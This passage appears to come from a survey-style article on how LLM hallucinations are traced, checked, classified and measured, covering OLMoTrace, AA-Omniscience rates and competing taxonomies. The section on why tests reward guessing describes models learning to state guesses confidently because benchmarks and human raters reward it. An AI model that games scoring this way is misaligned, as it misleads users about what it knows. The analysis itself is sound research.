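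The researchers then searched training texts for some of the errors. Of the 73 package names that OLMo invented, 28 (38%) appeared in its training data. For the other seven models, they found between 42% and 72% of the invented names in publicly available web text. The 72% is for Llama 3 70B and represents only 21 of 29 names.

Finding a name in the training data doesn't mean the data contained a false statement. When the researchers read a sample of the matching documents, they found names that belonged to a private file in someone's project, an outdated package or a program in another language, so the original code may have been correct. Sometimes a package had a different name in the index. One name counted as hallucinated was rest_framework, which programmers do import. The index lists the package as djangorestframework, so the model's code may have been correct too.

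Newer models still invent packages. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, a 2026 test of five models, found that between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages they mentioned didn't exist. GPT-4 Turbo, the best model Spracklen and colleagues tested in 2024, had a rate of 3.59%.

By contrast, when models named the wrong university for a US senator, the correct one was commonly available in the web text that the researchers searched when checking the Llama models, so these were mostly Type A errors. Models also described meetings between people whose lives never overlapped, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. Such pairs of names rarely appeared in the same document, so the models were probably not repeating a false story.

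The types differ slightly in meaning between tasks. In the senator task, a Type B error required a document that implied the false claim. In the meeting task, it required only that both names appear in one document, even if the document never mentioned a meeting. The researchers also checked for the "correct fact" about a meeting indirectly, by looking for each person's dates of birth and death, from which a reader could work out that the two never met.

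In summarisation, most of the errors had little to do with missing knowledge. In 83% of the 100 hallucinated statements that the researchers examined from the better-performing models, the model had misprocessed the article, and in the other 17% it had added an outside fact. Maynez and colleagues, who studied older models and a different dataset, had found more added facts than misprocessing. OLMo added facts much more often than the better-performing models, in 46% of a separate sample of 50 statements. The researchers compared each addition that they could check with ten relevant training documents, and found no evidence for any of the additions.

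The main weakness of the analysis is that only OLMo's training data were public. For the Llama models, the researchers searched C4, a large collection of web pages, and for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 they used OpenWebText. If a fact is missing from C4, Llama may still have learned it elsewhere, so an apparent Type C error could really be Type A or B. The search also misses facts that documents imply without stating.

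A false claim in the training data doesn't fully explain an error either. *From Architecture to Output*, a 2026 study of where hallucinations originate, planted falsehoods and compared models trained on matched data. Whether a falsehood led to an error depended strongly on the model's mixer, the component that combines information from different parts of the text.

### Training data that researchers built themselves

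The check is exact when researchers control all of a model's training data. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) trained models only on facts from a database. Each fact had a subject, a relation and an object, such as a person, "date of birth" and a date. They then gave a model a subject and relation and had it fill in the object. They counted the object as a hallucination if the training data never paired it with that subject and relation.

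Even the largest and longest-trained model got wrong about 5% of the facts in its training data, although that data covered only 1% of the database. These mistakes resemble Type A errors, but this time the right answer was certainly in the data. Reaching 5% took a model about ten times larger than is usually recommended for that amount of data. Always choosing the most probable next word reduced the rate to about 1.5%, but the model then gave fewer of the valid answers when a question had several, such as who wrote a paper. On facts that were not in the training data, every model was wrong at least half the time.

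These rates may not apply to ordinary models, because each fact in the experiment appeared only once in each pass through the training data, while web text repeats many facts in different words. "In the training data" also needs careful definition. A model might work out someone's age from a date of birth, and a program that searched the data only for the age would label the correct answer a hallucination. To avoid this, Hron and colleagues either included all the facts about a subject in the training data or left them all out.

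### Tracing output to open data

A few developers publish the training data for their full-sized models, so anyone can search it for the source of an answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for Ai2's OLMo models. The tool searches for passages in an answer that appear word for word in the training data, which for one model consist of 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. The search takes about 4.5 seconds because the tool uses an index that sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it. The tool keeps the passages that are longest and have the least common words, finds up to ten documents for each, and ranks them by relevance.

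In one example, OLMo writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. The tool highlights the words and lists documents that contain them, often with the address of the original web page. The user can then read the passage in context and decide whether to trust the source. The tool shows only that the wording was in the training data, so the user still has to judge whether the claim is true.

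The tool can also help explain an error. One OLMo model gave its training cut-off as August 2023, although its pretraining data ended in December 2022. Liu (2025), in *Going beyond open data*, reports that the tool found the false date in examples from a later stage of training. Ai2 then removed such dates from the training examples for a larger model. By Bang and colleagues' definition, the false date was not a hallucination, because the first model's training examples supported it.

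Often the search finds nothing useful. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, Willison (2025) describes asking a newer version of OLMo for a short biography of himself. The model's reasoning included the false claims that he co-founded the company Cohere and works at Anthropic, but the tool matched stock phrases in the output, such as "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", to documents about other people.

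A word-for-word match shows that a phrase was in the training data, but the document may have quoted the phrase to refute it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating matching documents as the cause of an answer or as evidence for it. Finding no match proves even less, since the model may have learned the same fact in other words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, a 2026 study, found a similar problem with code. Renaming variables broke up the matching text, and for longer snippets OLMoTrace then ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did.

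Counting how often wording appears in the training data is not a reliable way to detect hallucination. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, counted how often short sequences of words from questions and answers occurred in the 1.3 trillion tokens used to train the RedPajama models. Models made somewhat fewer errors when the wording of a question was common in the data. But the counts scored only about 0.6 at separating right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Very common answers were often wrong, perhaps because the model was repeating a stock phrase. Counts worked much better when the answer was a short extract from a supplied passage.

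Other methods try to estimate which documents influenced an answer, typically by comparing how training on the document and training on the answer would each change the model's parameters. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, an October 2026 study, tested these methods on models that had learned made-up facts, so the source of each fact was known. The methods did worse when several documents stated the same fact, or when other documents used similar words without stating it. The useful evidence was usually in a small part of a document, and standard methods diluted it by averaging over the whole text. Web data contain many repeated facts and similar wording, so tracing a real answer to its source is likely to be harder.

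## Checking output against established facts

Tracing a false answer to its source helps developers, but most users only want to know whether the answer is true. To check this, a tester has to compare the answer with a reference, such as an encyclopedia, court files or medical guidelines. Zhang and colleagues report that recent hallucination research concentrates on this check, partly because false statements about the world cause more trouble in practice than other types of hallucination.

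### From an answer to a verdict

To check output against established facts, a tester splits the output into claims, chooses an authoritative source for each claim, looks up the evidence, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it, or does neither.

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked several models for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. GPT-4o replied that the dissertation, "completed in 2002 at CMU", was called "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". The university library's catalogue would be a good authority for checking this reply. It would support the claim about Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) but contradict the year and the title, because Kalai finished the dissertation in 2001 and gave it a different title.

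How bad this answer looks depends on how its errors are counted. Kalai and colleagues' theory treats any answer with at least one falsehood as an error, so this one counts as an error, though they think it would be natural to recognise degrees of error. A tester who counts individual claims would find two out of three false, or two out of four if the implied claim that Kalai wrote a dissertation is included. A percentage of false claims is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the tester split the answer into claims.

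Choosing a source to check against is harder for open questions than for dissertations. Zhang and colleagues point out that no single source covers everything a chatbot might be asked, and that the best one for a given prompt and answer is hard to pick in practice. One way around this is to have the model choose the sources. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) started conversations from 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding, and required the models to cite sources in their answers. A judging program then searched the web repeatedly, opened the full texts, including PDFs, and checked whether the cited material supported what the model had written. The best system tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a hallucination rate of about 30%.

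Checking a claim against the page it cites is partly a test of faithfulness. A true claim fails if the cited page doesn't mention it, and a claim that accurately repeats a mistake from the page could pass. A tester who cares only about truth would need to check the claim against other sources.

Readers can check some claims without looking anything up, for example by counting letters. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, and it answered 2 or 3 each time.

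### Wrong names and wrong relations

Zhang and colleagues call output that fails this check fact-conflicting hallucination. In their example, a user asks who the mother of Afonso II of Portugal was, and the model names Queen Urraca of Castile instead of Dulce of Barcelona. They distinguish such errors from answers that are merely useless. If a model is asked for the capital of France and answers "the capital of a European country", they call the answer ambiguous. They would count "London" as a hallucination.

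Huang and colleagues divide factual errors into two groups. The first, factual contradiction, covers output that can be checked against real-world information and contradicts it. They report that this is the most frequent kind and split it into entity errors, where the output names the wrong entity, and relation errors, where it gives the wrong relation between entities. Their example of both is a model's claim that Thomas Edison "developed the first practical telephone and invented the light bulb". The telephone claim is an entity error because the inventor was Alexander Graham Bell, and the light bulb claim is a relation error because Edison improved existing designs.

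This distinction is weaker than it looks. Both claims about Edison pair an inventor with an invention, and they get different labels only because Huang and colleagues would correct them differently. The answer about Afonso could also get either label. Urraca of Castile was his wife, so a tester could replace her name with "Dulce" or replace "mother" with "wife". The user's question makes the first correction more natural, but if the same sentence appeared in a biography, two careful annotators might well agree that it was false but disagree about the label.

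The verdict on the light bulb example also depends on what "invented" means. Huang and colleagues write in one place that Edison did not invent it and in another that he was not its sole inventor. The first statement directly contradicts the model's claim, but the second allows that Edison was one of the inventors, which would make the claim more misleading than false.

### The Parisian tiger

Huang and colleagues' second group is factual fabrication, meaning claims that established knowledge cannot verify. Their example is a model's answer about the environmental effects of building the Eiffel Tower, which includes the claims that the construction led to the extinction of the "Parisian tiger" and that the tower is widely recognised as having sparked the global green architecture movement. Huang and colleagues call the tiger claim an unverifiability hallucination and the green architecture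 claim an overclaim, a statement that lacks general validity because of subjective bias.

Neither is a good example of a claim that cannot be verified. A tiger living near Paris in the 1880s would have left many traces in zoology books and newspapers, so the absence of any mention there is strong evidence that there was none. The earlier claim that 61 men first painted the tower is different, because a payroll from 1889 could easily have been lost. The absence of a record refutes a claim only when someone would probably have made one and the tester has looked where it would be.

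A tester could also check the overclaim, because "widely recognized" is a claim about what people think. The tester could see how many histories of architecture mention the tower, and if hardly any do, the claim is false. "The Eiffel Tower is the most beautiful building in Paris" would be a better example of subjective bias, because no survey could settle whether it is true.

A finer scheme deals with some of this. Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, introduced FAVA, a model that marks and corrects factual errors in text, along with six categories for it to use:

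| FAVA's category | What it covers | Nearest category in Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| entity | a wrong name, date or other item in an otherwise correct statement | entity error |
| relation | a wrong connection between items | relation error |
| contradictory | a whole statement that evidence contradicts | factual contradiction |
| invented | something that does not exist | unverifiability |
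| subjective | an opinion or bias presented as fact | overclaim |
| unverifiable | a statement that may be true but that available evidence cannot confirm | unverifiability |

The new split between "invented" and "unverifiable" is useful because an editor would treat the two differently. The tiger is invented and has to be cut, while the number of painters is unverifiable and could stay if someone found a source. With a "contradictory" category, the tester also doesn't have to blame a single word when the whole sentence is wrong. For Afonso's mother, though, the tester still has to choose between entity and relation.

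### Claims that nobody can check

Both surveys count unsupported claims as hallucinations, which for Zhang and colleagues includes even an idea for a research paper.

Splitting the output into claims removes part of the difficulty. "Someone should test whether city bees sleep less than country bees" is a suggestion, so it is neither true nor false. Only the factual statements that come with it, such as "nobody has studied this", can be checked. The same is true of recipes, jokes and plots for novels. A hypothesis, however, is a claim. If the model writes "City bees probably sleep less", no reference work will confirm or refute it, and it fails under Zhang and colleagues' rule even though it is hedged.

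One objection to counting unverifiable output as hallucination is that the label depends on the tester's resources as well as the output. Suppose a model correctly names the first headteacher of a village school. A tester who checks only Wikipedia will find nothing and count the answer as a hallucination, while one who visits the county archive will find the name. If the archive puts its records online next year, the first tester could confirm the same answer, which was correct all along. The rule also favours models that stick to famous subjects, because true statements about obscure ones are harder to confirm.

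Letting unsupported claims pass would reward the inventions that are hardest to catch. A model could fill a biography with invented meals, conversations and childhood pets, and every detail would pass if nobody had recorded the truth. Readers would believe these details because the model states them as facts.

Counting unsupported claims separately from false ones seems best. The tester can then check whether the model presented each unsupported claim as established. The exact number in "61 men first painted it" implies that somebody has a record. "Probably a few dozen men painted it, though I have no source for that" is just as hard to verify, but the reader can tell how much to rely on it.

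### Whose facts, and from when

Even when sources address a claim, the verdict on it can change over time. Huang and colleagues use the example of asking who would be the Democratic candidate in the 2024 US presidential election. "Joe Biden" was a reasonable answer until 21 July 2024, when Biden withdrew and endorsed Kamala Harris. A tester using reference material from June would have marked "Harris" wrong. The model in their example answered that Michelle Obama had announced her candidacy and was leading in the polls, which was never true.

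Huang and colleagues trace both kinds of failure, the old answer and the invented one, to the limits of what a model has learned. A fact-checker will mark both false, although Bang and colleagues do not regard the old answers as hallucinations. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a large set of factual questions built by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues think it reasonable for a model with an older training cut-off to lose points, because recent knowledge is valuable. The effect was small, since fewer than 2% of the questions had answers that first became public in 2025.

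Sources from the same day can also disagree. In Huang and colleagues' passage about the Nile, the river is "traditionally considered the longest river in the world", which is true even if the Amazon is longer, as some researchers claim. If a model drops "traditionally considered" and writes that the Nile is the longest river, some sources support it and others contradict it, so the result depends on which source the tester chooses.

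Test designers avoid such disputes by choosing questions with one short answer. An AI system wrote the questions for AA-Omniscience from authoritative sources and then revised them. One draft question was which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases have, so the system narrowed the question to the Privy Council case decided in 2020. It dropped a question about the output of the Bingham Canyon mine at a copper price of 70 cents per pound because the question was too ambiguous to fix. Some mistakes remained, and Artificial Analysis (2026) revised "ambiguous or erroneous questions" for version 1.1, released in October 2026. If the answer key is wrong, a model's correct answer can be counted as a hallucination.

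Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Someone who saw only the prompt and the answer couldn't detect that error. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested models on questions with a missing referent, where the model has to work out which person or thing the user means. When models answered such questions, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, and they mentioned an assumption or the missing information in only 27 of 471 answers. Some of the wrong answers may be true of a different person or thing from the one the user meant.

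### Three rates from the same answers

After judging every answer, the tester has to turn the verdicts into a rate. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 20 incorrectly, and declines the other 20.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 20 ÷ 100 | 20% |
| questions the model attempted | 20 ÷ 80 | 25% |
| questions it did not answer correctly | 20 ÷ 40 | 50% |

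Someone asking these questions would receive a false answer 20% of the time. Of the answers the model gives, 25% are false, which is the measure Bang and colleagues use for short questions. Of the questions the model does not answer correctly, 50% receive a false answer.

Artificial Analysis uses the last measure and calls it the hallucination rate. This rate can rise even when a model improves. If the model above correctly answers one of the questions it used to decline, its rate rises from 50% to 51.3%, because it still has 20 wrong answers, but they are now divided by 39 questions it didn't get right instead of 40.

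In the test itself, models have no documents and no search tool. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, and that declining is better than being wrong. Another model grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coke, to one decimal place, and the correct answer is 24.8. The answer "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain without checking a source counts as not attempted. The full formula is

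hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (partly correct + incorrect + not attempted)

so a vague answer that is roughly right lowers the rate just as a refusal does. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 private questions, and each model goes through them once.

### The autumn 2026 figures

The rates for two Google models and Claude Opus 5.5 come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (28 October 2026), and the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026). "Effort" is the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

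| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate | Right, out of all questions | Wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | 59% | 65–79% | 12–21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | 50% | about 65% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% | 58% | 4–5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% | 48% | about 2% |

The last column and the first two entries in the column before it are estimates from rounded figures. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Only one combination of right and wrong answers fits Opus's net score of 48 and its rate of 50%. Astra's estimate is a range because the company reports that only Claude Fable 5.2 got more questions right than Astra.

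The hallucination rate can be misleading on its own, as Fable's results show. At maximum effort, Fable got 79% of questions right and had a net score of 67 on an undated Artificial Analysis leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrong, or 57% of those it didn't get right. That 57% is its hallucination rate, which is higher than Opus's even though Fable gives fewer wrong answers to the same questions.

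Carbon's rate is nearly three times Argon's, but out of every hundred questions, Carbon also answered ten more correctly and only two or three more incorrectly. Many people would accept that trade-off, though perhaps not for questions about drug doses.

A low rate doesn't require much knowledge either. The third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, and a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. The net score has a milder version of the same weakness. Such a model would get a net score of 0, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025. (In practice, even the most cautious of those models attempted 42% of the questions.)

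The rate also depends on the effort setting. Carbon's is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort, so comparing companies' models at different settings partly compares the settings. Rates can change even more between versions of one company's models. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate at maximum effort had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra on the earlier version of the test. On the new version, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50%, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% is worse.

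Only an expert would be expected to answer these questions, the designers removed those that had become too easy, and the model cannot search for anything. The figures therefore do not show that 59% of what GPT-6.2 Astra tells people is false. They also do not measure unfaithful summaries or contradictions within a long answer.

Artificial Analysis describes its hallucination rate as a model's tendency to guess when it does not know the answer. The rate is based on wrong answers, though, and these may not all be guesses. The model may have picked a name at random, or it may have learned a false one from its training data and be sure of it, and the grader marks both answers wrong.

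### Why tests reward guessing

If guessing does produce many of these errors, the scoring of other tests may encourage it. When a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", an answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while declining earns 0. A model therefore gets its best average score by always answering, even if it is picking a birthday at random with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its grading instructions may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

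The model that got 60 questions right, got 20 wrong and declined 20 would rank below a second model that behaved the same way but guessed on the 20 hard questions instead of declining them, and got five right. The second model would score 65 rather than 60, but it would give 35 wrong answers rather than 20.

Kalai and colleagues' remedy is to put a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) points. The average score for answering becomes

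p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t) = (p − t) ÷ (1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.5 a mistake costs one point, and with t at 0.9 it costs nine. (For 0.75 the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) At one point per mistake, the cautious model scores 60 − 20 = 40 and the guesser 65 − 35 = 30, so the ranking reverses.

The net score in AA-Omniscience is this calculation with t at 0.5, except for how it treats partly correct answers. Some human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have also penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the threshold, which most earlier tests of hallucination don't do. If the threshold isn't stated, a cautious model scores higher under one penalty and a bold model under another, and developers have no way to agree on which is better. A model that is told the threshold can be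 bold at 0.5 and cautious at 0.9, and a tester can check whether its behaviour changes as it should.

They also want this scoring in the tests that developers already compete on, because a model that does well on one hallucination test but loses a few points on the other tests will still look worse. The index that Artificial Analysis uses to rank models has moved a little in this direction. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the index, with 10% for right answers and 5% for a low hallucination rate. For the model with 60 right answers, one more guess would raise its total only if the guess had more than a 77% chance of being right. Most of the index still consists of tests that give a model no points for saying it doesn't know.

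The main objection is that the calculation doesn't fully support the conclusion. It shows how a model should answer to maximise its test score, but not that developers train models to maximise such scores, or that models would stop guessing if the scoring changed. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the point about grading, but adds that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A model trained on those ratings would learn to state guesses confidently even if every public benchmark adopted Kalai and colleagues' formula.

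The AA-Omniscience results suggest that the scoring of public tests doesn't by itself determine how often models give wrong answers instead of declining. Google got Argon's rate down to 4% while most of those tests still gave no credit for declining. Under the same instruction to decline when unsure, models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave a wrong answer on half or more of the questions they didn't get right. The companies' training choices must account for much of that difference, though test scores may well influence those choices.

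A penalty also works only if the model can tell when it is likely to be wrong, and the wording of answers gives little sign that it can. In *Wrong with Confidence*, models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. These figures may understate what the models could do, since nobody had asked them how sure they were. Kalai and colleagues also cite research showing that a model's internal activity carries information about whether its answer is accurate, and training with penalties might teach models to use that information. Such training would do little for stable errors like Llama's about Rosa Parks, because under Kalai and colleagues' own formula, a model that is 99% confident in a false answer should give it.

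## How the main schemes sort the same outputs

Each of the four best-known classification schemes uses only some of the five checks. The same answer can therefore get different labels under different schemes, or no label.

The table labels each claim in the five Eiffel Tower outputs separately. The user's note wrongly says the tower was completed in 1899 (it was 1889), and the user asks the model to use the note to give the year and the tower's age in 2000. The table treats the note as the "source" in Ji and colleagues' sense. "Perhaps" marks a label that a scheme's definitions leave open, and "clash" means the contradiction between the two years in output D.

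| Output | Ji and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Bang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "1889." | intrinsic | input-conflicting | context inconsistency | intrinsic |
| B: "1899." | none | fact-conflicting | factual contradiction | none |
| C: "1899, so it was 111 years old in 2000." | year: none; age: intrinsic, perhaps extrinsic | year: fact-conflicting; age: input-conflicting and context-conflicting | year: factual contradiction; age: logical inconsistency, perhaps also context inconsistency | year: none; age: intrinsic |
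| D: 1899 at first, 1889 later | 1899: none; 1889: intrinsic; clash: perhaps none | 1899: fact-conflicting; 1889: input-conflicting; clash: context-conflicting | 1899: factual contradiction; 1889: context inconsistency; clash: logical inconsistency | 1899: none; 1889: intrinsic; clash: perhaps none |
| E: "1899, and 61 men first painted it." | year: none; painters: extrinsic | year: fact-conflicting; painters: fact-conflicting and input-conflicting | year: factual contradiction; painters: factual fabrication, perhaps also context inconsistency | year: none; painters: intrinsic and extrinsic |

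### Where the labels differ

All four schemes class A as a hallucination, although everything in it is true. That agreement depends on treating the note as the source. If the source were world knowledge, as it usually is for Ji and colleagues in question answering, A would have no fault and B would be an intrinsic hallucination. They don't settle which source applies when a user asks a question about a document. The note seems the better choice here, because the user told the model to use it.

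The schemes split evenly on whether B is a hallucination. Ji and colleagues call faithfulness an antonym of hallucination, so B doesn't count because it repeats the note. Bang and colleagues also exclude B. It contradicts the model's training data, but their extrinsic class covers only claims that the prompt neither supports nor refutes, and this prompt supports 1899. Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues count B as a hallucination because they check the year against real-world facts, and it is wrong.

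The age in C is true, but every scheme classifies it as a hallucination. Ji and colleagues' label depends on whether a note that gives only a year of completion contradicts "111 years old". A tester who subtracts 1899 from 2000 would find a contradiction and label the age intrinsic, while one who thinks the note gives no information about age would label it extrinsic. Bang and colleagues' label is intrinsic in both cases, because their intrinsic class also includes claims that the prompt merely fails to support. The age also conflicts with both the input and the year the model has just written, and that year is false, so the sentence contains all three of Zhang and colleagues' types.

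Only Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues have an obvious category for the conflict between the two years in D. For dialogue, Ji and colleagues treat the conversation so far as the source, so if the model had given the years in separate turns, the conflict could be another reason to class the second as an intrinsic hallucination. Neither of their classes covers a conflict within a single answer, though their general definition could, since it includes the word "nonsensical". Bang and colleagues mention conflict with a model's previous outputs when they introduce the subject, but neither of their definitions includes it.

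The painters in E get a label under every scheme, and two under some. Zhang and colleagues count unverifiable claims as fact-conflicting and unsupported additions as input-conflicting. Huang and colleagues define context inconsistency as unfaithfulness to the supplied text. Their main example, about the source of the Nile, is a contradiction, but elsewhere they apply the label to a model's assumption that a nurse is female when the text gives no gender. That is an addition, so the 61 painters probably qualify too.

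Three of the schemes have no class for the missing age in A, B, D and E. It might count as an instruction inconsistency in Huang and colleagues' scheme, but their only example of that class is a model that performs the wrong task altogether.

### Truth and faithfulness as two axes

A is true but unfaithful to the note, while B is faithful but false. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) organises its review of 105 evaluation methods around this difference. It separates an output's agreement with its source ("source faithfulness") from its agreement with the world ("world factuality"), which gives four combinations.

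Their example is a news item about Taylor Swift that gets the title of an album wrong, calling it *1988 (Taylor's Version)* when the real title is *1989*. The item also mentions Swift's boyfriend, the American football player Travis Kelce, but not his team. These are the four summaries they imagine, with the Eiffel Tower answers that belong beside them:

| | True of the world | False of the world |
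|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the source | mentions the album without its title | calls the album *1988*; output B |
| Unfaithful to the source | calls the album *1989*; output A | has Kelce playing for the Cincinnati Bearcats |

The summary without a title is faithful and true only because it leaves out the detail the source got wrong. A model could also write "The note gives 1899, but the tower was completed in 1889", which reports the note accurately and gives the right year.

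The grid works better for single claims than for whole answers. As a whole, C is unfaithful because of the age and false because of the year, so it would go in the bottom right-hand corner with the mistake about Kelce. But neither of its claims belongs there, since the year is faithful but false and the age is unfaithful but true. D has the same problem.

Even as a single claim, "61 men first painted it" doesn't fit any of the four cells. It belongs in the bottom row because the note doesn't support it, but nobody knows whether it is true, so it can't be assigned a column. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of hallucination benchmarks, also allows for undetermined claims. Adding "undetermined" as a third result on both axes would produce nine cells, and the claim about the painters would go in the one that is undetermined on both.

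A larger grid still wouldn't cover everything. If a model wrote that 61 men painted the tower and later that 58 did, both claims would go in the same cell, and the grid wouldn't show that they contradict each other. When a question comes without a source document, the answer has no position on the source axis, so the outdated "Tokyo" and the invented "Cape Town", both wrong answers about the latest Summer Olympics, would be classified only as false.

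### Two words with several meanings

Shared vocabulary partly hides some of the disagreements in the first table. "Context" is the worst case, because Zhang and colleagues use it for what the model has already written, while Huang and colleagues use it for the text the user supplied. Output A is therefore a "context inconsistency" in Huang's scheme but not a "context-conflicting hallucination" in Zhang's. Combining counts of "context" errors from papers that follow the two surveys would mix misread documents with self-contradictions.

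At least one more sense is in use. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on who is accountable for harm from language models, lists "contextual irrelevance", meaning content that is accurate but does not do what the prompt asked. The answer "Paris", from the model that was asked to translate a question about the capital of France, would fit this type.

The problem with "extrinsic" is subtler, because the two main definitions often agree. Ji and colleagues would call the painters extrinsic because the note doesn't mention them, and Bang and colleagues would do the same because the training data don't mention them either. The definitions would disagree if the model had written "1899, and it stands in Paris", since the note never mentions Paris. For Ji and colleagues, the location would be extrinsic because the note neither supports nor contradicts it. Bang and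 colleagues couldn't call it extrinsic, because the training data contain ample support for it, and their wording makes it intrinsic because the prompt doesn't support it.

When the model is given no document, the labels can swap in the other direction. The output "Cape Town" contradicts world knowledge, so a tester who follows Ji and colleagues' account of question answering would call it intrinsic, but Bang and colleagues use it as an example of an extrinsic hallucination.

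Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, mixes the two senses of extrinsic hallucination in a single entry. The entry follows Bang and colleagues in defining it as text inconsistent with the training data, but one of its examples is Ji and colleagues' summary that adds vaccine trials in China, which the source article doesn't mention. We can't tell whether the training data also omit such trials without checking, and if the model was trained on news from 2020, the data may well include them.

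### Whether a false answer is a hallucination

Bang and colleagues think the confusion is about more than terminology. They say both Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues "conflate hallucination with factuality" by counting output as a hallucination when it conflicts with real-world facts.

"Conflate" seems too strong a description of Huang and colleagues' scheme, which puts factuality and faithfulness in separate classes, so a reader can see that A and B have different faults. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) repeats the mistake in trying to support Bang and colleagues. It objects that the split between faithfulness and factuality mixes up where an error comes from with the standard for judging it. In its example, the prompt dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the prompt. Huang and colleagues would class this answer as a context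 inconsistency, like A.

The charge is stronger for output that has no source document. Huang and colleagues count two such claims as hallucinations: that Edison invented the light bulb, which they trace to a misconception repeated in the training data, and that Michelle Obama was running for president in 2024, which the model made up. They distinguish the two when they discuss causes, but if a tester records only "factuality hallucination", a developer choosing a remedy can't tell whether the model learned the falsehood or invented it.

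Some experimental evidence also favours checking the two things separately. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) studied a training method that protects privacy by limiting how much a model can learn from any one example. They mostly use "hallucination" to mean false information that the training data don't support. They could check for this because they used GPT-J, an older model with public pretraining data, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles created after those data end. They then gave the model the titles of articles about AI and had it write the text.

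Graduate students judged the claims in a sample of these texts twice, once for truth and once for support in the original article. On the 15 topics where the models did worst, the privately trained model and the ordinary one had almost the same average score for truth (0.17 and 0.18), but the private model scored lower for support (0.09 compared with 0.19). The sample is small, though, and a claim missing from one article may still have support elsewhere in the training data.

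The best objection to Bang and colleagues' definitions is that users can't see the training data and usually want to know whether the answer is true. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which presents a questionnaire for users of language models, points out that people meet "confident falsehoods" whatever researchers call them and have to decide what to do. Under Bang and colleagues' definitions, a model could repeat every popular myth in its training data and still have a hallucination rate of zero, so a company that advertised it as free of hallucinations would mislead nearly all its customers.

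The reply weakens Bang and colleagues' case for defining "hallucination" their way, but it doesn't refute their distinction, because they agree that truth matters and want separate tests for it. Their definition was also meant to avoid relying on an outside authority, but in practice they use Wikipedia as a stand-in for training data that most testers can't search. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) defends this choice as "a documented approximation rather than an implicit one". Stating the assumption is better than leaving it implicit, but Wikipedia is still an outside authority.

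Most readers would find it clearer to call B a false answer that the note supports, and "Tokyo" a false answer that the training data support, than to argue about whether either is a hallucination.

### Overlaps, gaps and mixed principles

A classification is easiest to use if its classes don't overlap, every case has a class, and a single principle separates the classes. None of the four schemes meets all three conditions.

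| Scheme | Can one claim fall into two classes? | What has no clear class | What separates the classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | no, once the source is fixed | false claims that the source supports; clashes within an answer | whether the source contradicts the claim or is silent |
| Zhang and colleagues | yes | bad reasoning that involves no false or conflicting claim | which reference the claim conflicts with |
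| Huang and colleagues | yes | very little | the reference at first, then several principles |
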